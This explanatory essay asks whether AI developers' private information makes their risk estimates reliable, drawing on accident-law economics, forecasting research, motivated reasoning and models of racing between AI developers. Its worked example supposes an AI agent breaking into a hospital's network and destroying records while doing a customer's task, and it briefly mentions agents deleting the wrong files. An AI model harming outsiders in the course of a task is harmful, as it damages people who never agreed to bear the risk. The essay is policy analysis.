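# Do AI developers judge the risks of their own systems accurately?

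## Why does it matter who knows more about a risk?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large AI models and decide when to release them and with what safeguards. A developer builds its model, tests it before release and watches how people use it afterwards, so it knows facts about the model's dangers that regulators, courts and the public don't. Economists call such facts private information. Having these facts is different from judging the risk, which means using the facts to estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be.

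A common argument in AI policy is that a developer knows its model best, so lawmakers and courts should trust its judgment of the risks. They could do this by leaving safety decisions to the developer and holding it liable for any harm that follows, or by relying on the risk assessments it writes. Whether that trust is justified depends on how accurately people with more information judge a risk when they are under financial and competitive pressure.

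The argument is older than today's AI and comes from the economics of accident law, which compares the main legal tools for controlling dangerous activities.

### Three ways to control a danger

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent, a model that operates computers on a user's behalf. There is some chance that the agent, while working on a customer's task, will break into a hospital's network and destroy its records. The hospital is not a customer and has no contract with anyone involved. The numbers used here come from an example of an unspecified accident in Shavell (2002), *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, with the amounts put in millions of dollars. The loss would be $100 million. If the company takes no special care, the chance of the accident is 15%. A round of testing and safeguards costing $3 million lowers the chance to 10%, and a more thorough round costing $6 million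 lowers it to 8%.

The $3 million round is best for society. It prevents $5 million of harm on average, while spending another $3 million on the thorough round would prevent only $2 million more. But if no legal rule applies, the company has no financial reason to spend anything, because the hospital bears the loss.

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. The company now expects to pay an average of $15 million if it does nothing, $13 million if it buys the moderate round (the $3 million plus a 10% chance of the $100 million bill), and $14 million if it buys the thorough one. It buys the moderate round because that is the cheapest option, and no official has to tell it to. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

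The more usual rule is negligence, under which the injurer pays only if it took less care than a court requires. Suppose a court would require the moderate round of testing. A company that skips it saves $3 million but faces an expected bill of $15 million, so it does the testing. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, points out that negligence is harder for courts to apply. Under either rule a court has to establish that the company caused the harm and how large the harm was, but under negligence it must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the company took. Another weakness is that a company that has done its $3 million of testing owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so it has no reason to count the remaining 10% chance of an accident when it decides how widely to sell the agent, or whether to sell it at all.

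Ex ante regulation requires safety measures, tests or approval before any harm occurs. An agency might forbid the release of any such agent until its developer has completed the $3 million round. This rule would apply before any hospital loses its records and without a victim having to sue. But the agency must know in advance that this round is worth its price, that the thorough one is not, and which agents this finding applies to.

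The choice between strict liability, negligence and regulation determines whose estimate of the danger decides a company's precautions. Under strict liability, the company acts on its own estimate. Under negligence, it acts on the court's estimate, as far as it can predict it, and under regulation, it acts on the agency's.

### Shavell's case for leaving decisions to those who know

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when liability or regulation is preferable in two 1984 articles. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* names four things that should decide between them: the difference in knowledge between private parties and a public authority, the chance that the injurer could not pay in full, the chance that nobody would sue, and administrative cost. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* states the argument mathematically.

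Liability has an advantage over regulation when the people creating a risk know more about it than a regulator does, because liability leaves the decision to them. A man felling a tree in his backyard can see how it leans and where the neighbor's garage stands. A regulator can't, and would have to write one rule for all trees. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a working paper (Shavell, 1983), gives a numerical example in which different parties could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are distributed. The best uniform rule makes everyone spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount for a party that could cause $55,000 of harm. Less dangerous parties then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little, whereas under liability each party matches its spending to the harm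 it could cause.

That advantage shrinks if the injurer cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. Such an injurer is called judgment-proof, and it has no financial reason to guard against the part of the loss that exceeds its assets. If the developer of the agent were a start-up worth $30 million, the $3 million round of testing would save it only $1.5 million in expected payments under strict liability, so it would skip the testing. Shavell's survey shows that negligence gives such a company a stronger incentive, because it escapes liability altogether by taking the required care. The start-up would then save $4.5 million in expected payments, which is more than the testing costs. With few enough assets, it would skip the testing under either rule.

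An injurer may also never face a lawsuit. The harm may be hard to trace to its source, appear only after many years, or be spread so thinly across many people that no single victim finds it worth suing. Shavell had environmental and health risks in mind, such as a lung cancer that might have been caused by a workplace, by X-rays or by neither. Similarly, someone who loses savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice may never learn whose AI model cloned the voice.

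In the working paper's example, regulation overtakes liability when parties own too little and victims sue too rarely. Liability does better than the regulator's crude $86.12 rule when parties own $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time, and also at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the rule does better, even though the regulator knows no more than in the other two cases.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong.

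Shavell thought that actual law roughly fitted this scheme. Society leaves everyday accidents between neighbors and passers-by mostly to liability and regulates activities that threaten health or the environment. He also stressed that the two tools work best together in most cases. When liability gives parties a reasonable incentive, the regulator can set a low minimum and rely on the fear of being sued to make the more dangerous parties exceed it. In the example with $80,000 of assets, this lowers the best required spending from $86.12 to $70.

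Some of Shavell's criteria favor liability for AI, and others favor regulation. He observed that in many regulated fields the relevant knowledge is technical, and a public authority with expert staff may understand it better than the parties do. With advanced AI, the technical knowledge is largely inside the companies, which favors liability. But the worst harms that people fear from it could exceed any company's assets, which favors regulation.

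### What developers know that others do not

A developer knows how it trained its model, including which data it used, which dangerous material it filtered out, how it taught the model to refuse requests, which faults appeared during training, and how thoroughly its engineers fixed them. An outsider can question the finished model but cannot reconstruct that history from its answers.

The company also has the results of its internal tests, including those it never published. These cover earlier versions of the model and versions without safeguards, which may reveal abilities that are not visible in the public version. The company also knows how hard its testers tried. A model's failure to plan a cyberattack is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability if specialists tested it for two months than if someone tried for an afternoon, and a reader of the published score often cannot tell how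 much effort was made.

Developers also have incident logs, which record what happens once people use the model. These include attempts at misuse, safeguards that failed, and near misses that never came before a court because they hurt nobody. For the agent in the example, the most useful evidence might be a dozen blocked attempts to enter a network without permission, none of which the hospital would know about.

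Finally, a developer's staff may use a new model for months before the public hears of it, so the company learns early about abilities that nobody outside has begun to prepare for. The developer also knows how much each safeguard would cost, how much delay it would cause, and how much less useful it would make the model. A regulator needs this information as much as it needs the odds of an accident.

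Developers don't know more than everyone else about every part of a risk. A hospital knows whether it keeps backups, and a business that builds a product on the model knows how its own customers behave. Victims often know more than the state about the extent of a harm and who caused it, as Shavell notes, though not when the danger is invisible to them. But the developer still knows more than outsiders about the model itself.

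Lawmakers can put this knowledge to use in two ways. One is to make developers pay for harm. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on that draft from the Institute for Law & AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) recommend this for frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. They argue that prescriptive rules work only if policymakers can identify the right precautions early, which is hard while good practice is still taking shape. Liability leaves the choice to "those closest to the ground (the companies themselves)". A company can then use its private information to choose precautions without having to share it with officials.

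The other way is to rely on what developers write. A company may publish a risk report, a system card (a description of a model's tests and known risks at release), or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use). Some laws now require such documents. They let others read part of the developer's private information, but only after the developer has selected it, interpreted it, and drawn a conclusion from it.

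### From facts to an estimate

Both ways require the developer to have the relevant facts, use them to estimate the risk accurately, and act on that estimate. The inventory above is evidence that developers have the facts, but not that their estimates are accurate.

In the agent example, the company might be strictly liable, rich enough to pay the full $100 million, and run by managers who have every log and test result but sincerely put each chance of an accident at a third of its true value. The $3 million round would then appear to save them about $1.7 million in expected damages, so they would decline to buy it. The hospital would face a 15% chance of disaster, even though reducing it to 10% was worth the price. The managers would have the same information advantage over a regulator as before, but if it asked them for a written assessment, they would report a 5% risk and believe it.

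Shavell's conclusions rest on both steps, as he acknowledges. In the basic version of his model, the parties know exactly what risks they create. More generally, he treats people as forward-looking and rational, which he presents as a working assumption for studying how legal rules affect conduct.

Shavell also considers mistaken beliefs in an extension of the model, where the regulator knows the size of one component of the harm and the parties do not. This component is the same for all parties and may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, but they act as if it were $10,000. If it is really $20,000, they take much too little care under liability. He finds that regulation is the better tool when the hidden component is much larger than the parties suppose.

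The argument for liability in Weil and Arnold's comments also depends on a company's beliefs. They count among liability's merits that it adjusts incentives to the harm that occurs "or that AI companies expect to occur". A court measures the harm after the event, but a company must choose its precautions beforehand, based only on the harm it expects. Weil and Arnold also reject a tax on AI risk, on the ground that measuring the risk in advance is not feasible. Yet a company deciding how much testing to do under the threat of liability has to attempt that measurement, at least roughly. Its rough estimate may still be likely to be more accurate than an official's if it errs in both directions, but that is much less certain if its errors tend in one direction.

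*Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2021) models an injurer and a victim who hold different beliefs about the probability of harm. Precautions reflect the injurer's beliefs under strict liability and the victim's beliefs under negligence. If a legislature adopts strict liability to make use of the developer's knowledge, precautions will therefore also reflect the developer's beliefs about the risk.

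The parties in Shavell's extension underestimate the danger because they lack a fact. $10,000 is the average of the three possible values, so over many cases they would be too pessimistic as often as too optimistic. The regulator could correct them by telling them the actual figure, if it were simple enough to convey. More information may not help a developer that already has the figure in its own files but gives it too little weight.

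## Can someone with more facts judge a risk less accurately?

Someone with more facts can judge a risk less accurately if their remaining errors lean in one direction. Statisticians divide the error in an estimate into bias and noise. Bias is consistent error in one direction, such as regularly underestimating the chance of an accident. Noise is scatter in both directions, so equally competent people looking at the same evidence might say 7% or 13%. More facts usually reduce noise but don't necessarily reduce bias.

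### The insider and the outsider

Suppose the true risk is r, and a person's estimates center on m with a standard deviation of s, which measures how widely they scatter around m. Each miss is the sum of two distances, one from the estimate to m and one from m to r. If we square the misses and average them, the cross term drops out, because the estimates fall above m by as much as they fall below it. That leaves:

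mean squared error = (m − r)² + s² = bias² + variance

Suppose the true risk is 10%. An insider at the developer has read every log, and her estimates center on 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An outsider has only the public documents, and his estimates center on 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The insider's mean squared error is 5² + 1² = 26, and the outsider's is 0² + 3² = 9. The outsider is more accurate, though the insider would probably impress a judge or a minister more because her estimates hardly vary.

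Her extra facts did help. Suppose a single test result would give her an estimate with a standard deviation of 10 points, and she always lowers her estimate by 5 points. Her mean squared error is 125 with one result. A hundred independent results cut the standard deviation to 1 point and the error to 26. More testing can't reduce the error below 25, the square of her 5-point bias.

These numbers are invented, and the insider would be more accurate if her bias were below about 2.8 points or the outsider's standard deviation were above about 5.1. Outsiders can also be biased.

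Asking more people helps outsiders more than insiders, because averaging reduces independent errors but not a shared bias. If ten outsiders make independent errors, the average of their estimates has a mean squared error of 0.9, compared with 25.1 for ten insiders who share the 5-point bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found the same pattern in real forecasts of political events, where simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. A company that polls its own staff may therefore find that they closely agree on a wrong figure.

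If outsiders knew that the insider's estimates always ran 5 points low, they could add the 5 points back, and her mean squared error would fall to 1, far below the outsider's 9. But this correction works this well only if the bias is stable. Suppose she is 2 points low on half of her company's models and 8 points low on the other half. Her average bias is still 5 points, but adding 5 now makes her estimates 3 points too high on the first half and leaves them 3 points too low on the second. Her mean squared error is then 10, slightly worse than the outsider's. The value of the insider's knowledge to a court or regulator therefore depends on whether they can learn the size and consistency of her bias.

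*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that separating bias from noise in a forecast of a single event is difficult and arguably impossible. Telling them apart takes many forecasts and a record of what happened after each.

### Facts that add noise

Extra facts can also make an unbiased judgment worse. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and others forecast the chance of two heads. A person who hears neither result should say 25% every time. A person who hears the first result should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. A third person hears two results but doesn't realize that one comes from an unrelated toss. He says 100% if he hears two heads and 0% otherwise.

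His forecasts still average 25%, so he has no bias, but he is wrong in a quarter of the rounds. With probabilities written from 0 to 1, his mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for the person who heard one relevant toss and about 0.19 for the person who knew nothing. He did worst even though he heard the most. A developer with thousands of test results runs the same risk if it can't tell which of them are relevant to harm outside the laboratory.

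The main data in *Bias, Information, Noise* come from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of people estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. Removing all noise from their forecasts would have cut the error by about 50%, removing all bias would have cut it by about 25%, and complete information would have removed the rest. The forecasters were scored on accuracy and gained nothing from any particular outcome. A developer has a financial stake in the answer, so its bias may be larger than theirs and could offset the advantage an insider has from its low noise.

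The tournament also suggests that bias is hard to remove. A tutorial warned participants against overconfidence and ignoring base rates (how often events of a given kind happen in general). Among people working alone, the tutorial cut error by about 6% through lower noise but by less than 1% through lower bias. Working in teams whose members challenged one another reduced bias more, enough to cut error by 4% to 6%.

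### Confidence and accuracy

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested how additional facts affect confidence. Eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students read a young man's case history in four installments. After each installment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right. Between the first installment and the last, accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

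Oskamp's study suggests that people who read a whole case file can become more confident but hardly more accurate. He used a single case and gave his judges no feedback, so the study doesn't show that case histories are useless.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran a much larger study over almost 20 years. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same.

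Some of the experts did have modest predictive skill. They used many analytical tools instead of one favorite and were less sure of themselves, but they were no better qualified than the other experts and no more likely to have access to classified information. That access is the closest thing in the study to a developer's private information, so this finding counts against the assumption that people with more information judge better.

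Tetlock's experts were also poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they stated didn't match how often the events happened. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 90% chance, about 90% of them happen. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that for his experts the figure was more like 70%.

Two things limit how far this applies to AI. First, politics may be so hard to predict that classified files couldn't have helped much. A developer studying its own model has an easier subject, at least when it is predicting what the model will do rather than how the world will react to it.

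Second, Oskamp and Tetlock showed that their subjects were overconfident, not that they underestimated danger. Overconfident forecasters give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, which Satopää and colleagues count as noise rather than bias. When a harm is rare, however, overconfidence often looks like underestimating danger. Someone who rightly thinks an accident is unlikely, but overrates the strength of the evidence, may say 1% when 5% would be correct.

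### The inside view and the outside view

Research on planning gives clearer evidence of errors in one direction. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics. They take the "inside view", basing forecasts on their own plan and the scenarios they can imagine, which makes the forecasts too optimistic. The "outside view" starts with how similar cases turned out.

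In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts leading a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making in the 1970s. After a year of work, he asked each member to write down how much longer the draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that the others had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

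Fox knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years. He had more of the relevant facts than anyone else in the room, but he hadn't connected them with the project until Kahneman asked.

This is a single anecdote, told from memory. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's planning anecdote* quotes an earlier version in which the chance of failure is 50% instead of 40%. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke. His general argument for the outside view is that well-chosen comparison cases show roughly where the answer should lie.

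Large construction projects have a long enough record for planners to make the correction routinely. Forecasters typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, according to Collins in *The outside view*. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, built a database of them, and planners have used it to adjust estimates for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail, a method called reference class forecasting. In 2005 the American Planning Association recommended that planners use this method alongside their usual ones, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

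An AI developer could do something similar with its safeguards. Its engineers know why the new filter is better than the last one, which is the inside view. To take the outside view, they would count how many earlier filters users got around within a month of release. Comparable cases would be much harder to find for an ability that no earlier model had.

### Weather forecasters, and which AI risks resemble the weather

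Some experts are well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on American forecasting programs and concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals ever studied, and credit their habit of making explicit predictions and revising them in response to clear, timely feedback.

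Weather forecasters' record still has flaws. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of forecasts for 42 American locations with the rain that fell. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate enough to take at face value. But when the channel gave a 20% chance of same-day rain, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. The human forecasters seemed to improve considerably on the computer models' output, but also to introduce this bias. Bickel and Kim suspected that the bias came from the editing software, which seemed to treat all chances below 30% as much the same "dry" forecast.

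The bias persisted even though the forecasters could check their work every day. However, two outside researchers could measure it by counting outcomes. Anyone who had read their results could have treated a 20% forecast from the channel as 5% or 6%, so the channel's knowledge was valuable to outsiders despite the bias.

Experts can learn good judgment only if their environment is predictable enough to learn from and they have long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Kahneman and Klein reached this conclusion together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although they came from rival schools, one skeptical of expert intuition and one admiring of it. They count long-term political forecasting among the fields where outcomes are effectively unpredictable.

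Some AI risks nearly meet these conditions. A developer can predict what share of attempts to extract malware from its model will get past a new filter, release the filter, and count the successes within a week. It can also predict how often an agent will delete the wrong file, then count how often it does. Employees who made many such predictions and checked them against the results could become about as well calibrated as weather forecasters.

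Even then, they would count only the failures that someone noticed. If a company's monitoring catches one break-in out of three, employees whose predictions match the logs perfectly will still estimate the risk at a third of its true value.

With other harms the feedback is slow or ambiguous. A developer may never hear of a fraud that someone committed with its model, and if a user's mental health declines over a year, nobody may be able to say what part the model played. Tests for dangerous abilities can mislead because they produce results quickly. A developer may predict how well its model will answer questions about growing a pathogen and learn the score within days, but the score doesn't check its estimate of how likely someone is to use the model to make a weapon.

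Developers get the least feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 5% per release, but the true figure is 10%. It would still have about a 35% chance of getting through ten releases without an accident, compared with about 60% if its estimate were right. Ten clean releases are therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure. If the two figures were 0.1% and 0.2%, it would take about 540 clean releases to provide equally strong evidence.

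A regulator could instead measure the developer's bias on frequent, minor failures and use it to correct the developer's estimates of catastrophic risk. That would work only if the bias were about the same for both.

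## How do profit and competition distort honest judgment?

The bias in a developer's risk estimates may grow with the commercial stakes, which would make it harder for a regulator to correct than a constant bias. When a company is about to release a model, a high estimate of the danger can delay revenue and give a rival the lead. The people making the estimate therefore have reason to hope for a low one, and this hope can change what they sincerely believe. Profit and competition can also affect who makes the estimate, how colleagues react to bad news, and how much care a company takes even when it judges the risk correctly.

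### Wanting a particular answer

People engage in motivated reasoning when they unknowingly weigh evidence in favor of the conclusion they want. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, but their wishes influence which memories they draw on and which standards of proof they apply. This is easiest to do when the evidence is ambiguous.

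In one of Kunda's earlier experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but men's consumption made no such difference. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, quotes Kunda's conclusion that self-serving biases "do not occur in the absence of motivational pressures".

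Something similar could happen when a developer tests whether a model can break into computers. The testers can question a failure by asking whether they gave the model good enough tools, or a success by asking whether the test was realistic. A team that hopes to release the model may question only the successes. Its conclusion would then be too optimistic, even if each objection were reasonable.

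In the best-known experiment on this effect, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*) gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and was offered a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the true figure, $30,560. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each paid $5,000 in mock legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

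When students learned their roles in the mock lawsuit before reading the case file, those playing the motorcyclist predicted awards about $18,600 higher than those playing the driver did, and 72% of pairs settled. When students learned their roles only after reading the file and making their predictions, the gap was about $6,900, which must have been chance because nobody yet had a side, and 94% of pairs settled. All the pairs had identical information, so private information can't explain why the first group disagreed more. In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a lecture on these experiments, Autor (2006) says the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. A developer's staff are in the same position as the first group, because they always know which side they are on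 before they see the test results.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller, and their statistical comparison with the original favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication successful. Spamann (2024) found a large bias in law students who had spent at most 40 minutes on a case. More than half of those assigned to argue for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, while fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the other side did.

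### Does experience or an accuracy bonus help?

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, doubt that professionals judge more accurately than students, because a lawyer who loses can blame the judge instead of her own forecast. In an experiment reported in *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people playing roles in which they had extensive experience were too optimistic. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports self-serving views of fairness among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

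*Improving Lawyers' Judgment* (Frenkel and Stark, 2016) describes a study of more than 2,000 California cases that compared trial results with the settlement offers the parties had rejected. Plaintiffs did no better at trial than the offer they had rejected in 61.2% of cases, and defendants in 24.3%. Defendants' mistakes cost an average of $1.14 million, compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs' mistakes. The lawyers' years of experience made no appreciable difference. These figures overstate the general rate of error, since parties who judged their cases well may have settled, and some litigants go to trial on principle. But they suggest that people still misjudge their cases when the stakes are large and their lawyers are experienced.

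Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested auditors, whose profession requires them to be impartial. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult problems with no clear answer under accounting rules. Half read that the company under review had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Auditors in the company group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the investor group. The company group's own valuations were also more favorable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

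This pressure was weak, because the clients were imaginary and nobody stood to lose a fee. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues asked people who were not auditors to advise the buyer or seller of a company. The advisers first gave a public valuation, which they had a reason to slant. In one experiment, they then gave a private valuation that only the experimenters would see, with a $3 bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure. The private valuations leaned the same way as the public ones, so the advisers apparently believed their own slanted figures. The bonus was small, but the result shows that asking someone for an honest private opinion may not produce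 an unbiased one.

In a company, many people review a risk estimate before anyone acts on it. This helps if they hope for different results. But if they all own shares that will rise when the model is released, they will tend to share a bias, which averaging their judgments can't remove.

### How selection turns noise into bias

People can also be too optimistic without wishful thinking. Suppose a company compares five designs for its agent. Each has a true accident risk of 10%, and the company's estimates are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the company picks the design with the lowest estimate, it picks the one whose risk it underestimated most, and that estimate will average about 6.5%.

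In *Rational Overoptimism* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen models people who start with different beliefs, reason correctly from them, and choose the action they think most likely to succeed. They therefore tend to choose actions whose chances they overrate, and the more options they have, the stronger this tendency. Someone who expected this could adjust for it, but the people in the model trust their starting beliefs and see no need to.

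Selection also applies to people. Those who think a technology's dangers are manageable are more likely to found, invest in or work for a company that builds it. If equally informed people disagree about a risk, the company will tend to attract those with lower estimates. But other things also influence this choice, and some people join AI companies because they think the danger is large.

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate found evidence of optimism among chief executives of large US companies between 1980 and 1994. An executive's job and reputation already depend on the company's fortunes, so a cautious executive would usually cash in stock options well before they expire. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they held on to valuable options for too long. Their odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher than other executives', and their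 companies' share prices fell by 0.9% on average when they announced one, compared with 0.12% for the others.

These executives did not, on average, gain by holding their options, which suggests they were not acting on accurate inside knowledge that the share price would rise. They had excellent access to information about their companies and had their own money at stake, yet they still seem to have been too optimistic about future profits. However, someone can overrate profits while judging the chance of an accident correctly.

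### The most optimistic company moves first

Selection for low estimates of danger is strongest when any one of several companies can act alone. Even if every company wants what is best for society and makes an unbiased estimate, the one with the lowest estimate decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

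Suppose several companies have trained similar models, and each could publish its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Once one company publishes, nobody can take the copies back. Publication would bring society $7 million in benefits and a 10% chance of a $100 million accident, for an average net loss of $3 million. The companies don't know the true chance of an accident, so each makes an independent, unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and publishes if its estimate is below 7%.

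A single company would make this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one company publishes is 29% with two companies, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Companies that publish will have estimated the risk at 5.4% on average, so an observer who looked only at them would conclude that developers underestimate risk by almost half, although no company in the example is biased.

The companies could avoid most of these mistakes by sharing their estimates. The average of five estimates falls below 7% only 1.3% of the time. A company acting alone could also set a stricter threshold because it knows that the others have the same choice. If each of the five published only when its estimate was below 4.5%, the chance that at least one would publish would fall back to about 16%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg favor this kind of deference to the group over acting on one's own judgment.

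The curse is weaker when companies make the same errors. If all five relied on the same flawed test, their estimates would be too low or too high together, and five companies would be little more dangerous than one. The effect reverses when every company has a veto. The most pessimistic company can then block a project, so worthwhile projects may never start.

### Why colleagues may ignore bad news together

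In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou explains how denial can spread within an organization. People in his model care about their future and feel hope or dread about it now. When bad news arrives, they can face it or put it out of their minds. Ignoring it spares them the dread but leads them to make worse decisions later.

Suppose an engineer owns shares in her company and sees test results suggesting that its new agent is dangerous. If her colleagues take the results seriously, the company will delay the launch and she expects to lose $20,000. If they ignore the results, she expects a scandal that will cost her $200,000. She prefers to ignore bad news when her expected loss exceeds $50,000, because the dread would then be worse for her than the consequences of her own mistakes. She will therefore respond to the results as her colleagues do, so the same people with the same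 test results could all take the danger seriously or all ignore it.

Denial spreads in Bénabou's model only when other people's denial makes the future worse for those who see the truth. If the deniers' misplaced confidence helped everyone else, for example by making the deniers work harder, the truth would be easier to face and denial would not spread. Denial also tends to pass from managers to subordinates, because a manager's mistakes affect everyone below. An organization may benefit from promising in advance to protect people who raise concerns, but still be tempted to silence them once they bring bad news.

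Bénabou supports the model with accounts of organizational failures. These accounts fit the model but don't rule out other explanations, such as fear of being fired. At AI companies, the model applies best to employees whose wealth is tied up in shares they can't yet sell. Employees who can sell their shares or easily change jobs have less to dread. Staff may also feel little need to deny a risk that would mainly harm outsiders, such as the hospital, but they then have less reason to prevent the harm.

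### Racing against rivals

Competition can make companies less careful even when nobody misjudges the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) showed this with a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI system, which will decide everyone's future. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's s is the chance that its system causes no disaster.

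A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes if:

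s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

To keep its place, the leader must hold its safety down to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), or to 1 if Δ/e is larger than that. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), its safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of only 0.5, its safety can be 0.6.

More rivals usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the leader's average advantage is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With full enmity, the model gives these chances of disaster:

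| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that the danger of a race generally increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team without this information has to set its safety level for an average race, while a leader that knows its advantage is small cuts safety to protect it. Extra teams and extra enmity matter most when taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does.

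These results depend on there being one race, one winner and one disaster that harms everyone. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety creates, so it doesn't cover biased judgment. But the race it describes gives developers a motive for bias, since a team that feels forced to cut safety would like to believe that the cut is harmless. Such a race could also produce another form of selection. Teams that honestly underestimate the danger would give up more safety for speed and win more often than equally capable teams that judge it correctly.

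### When accuracy pays

AI companies release many models, and their customers can leave after a bad one. Suppose the company in the hospital example faced no legal liability, but an accident would drive away customers worth $100 million in future profit. The $3 million round of testing would then pay for itself. If those customers were worth only $50 million, the testing would save $2.5 million, less than it cost, and the company would skip it.

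Reputation therefore works much like strict liability, and a biased company underestimates both penalties. The optimistic managers in that example would decline the testing even with $100 million of business at stake. They would have a strong financial reason to discover their mistake, but so did the overconfident executives in Malmendier and Tate's study.

Competition rewards accurate risk estimates only if customers notice failures and know which company caused them. Business users will notice when an agent deletes their files, so companies have good reason to predict such errors accurately. But customers can't easily tell whether a company has underestimated the risk of a rare disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld unfavorable findings. A careful company would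 then get little credit for being more accurate than a careless one.

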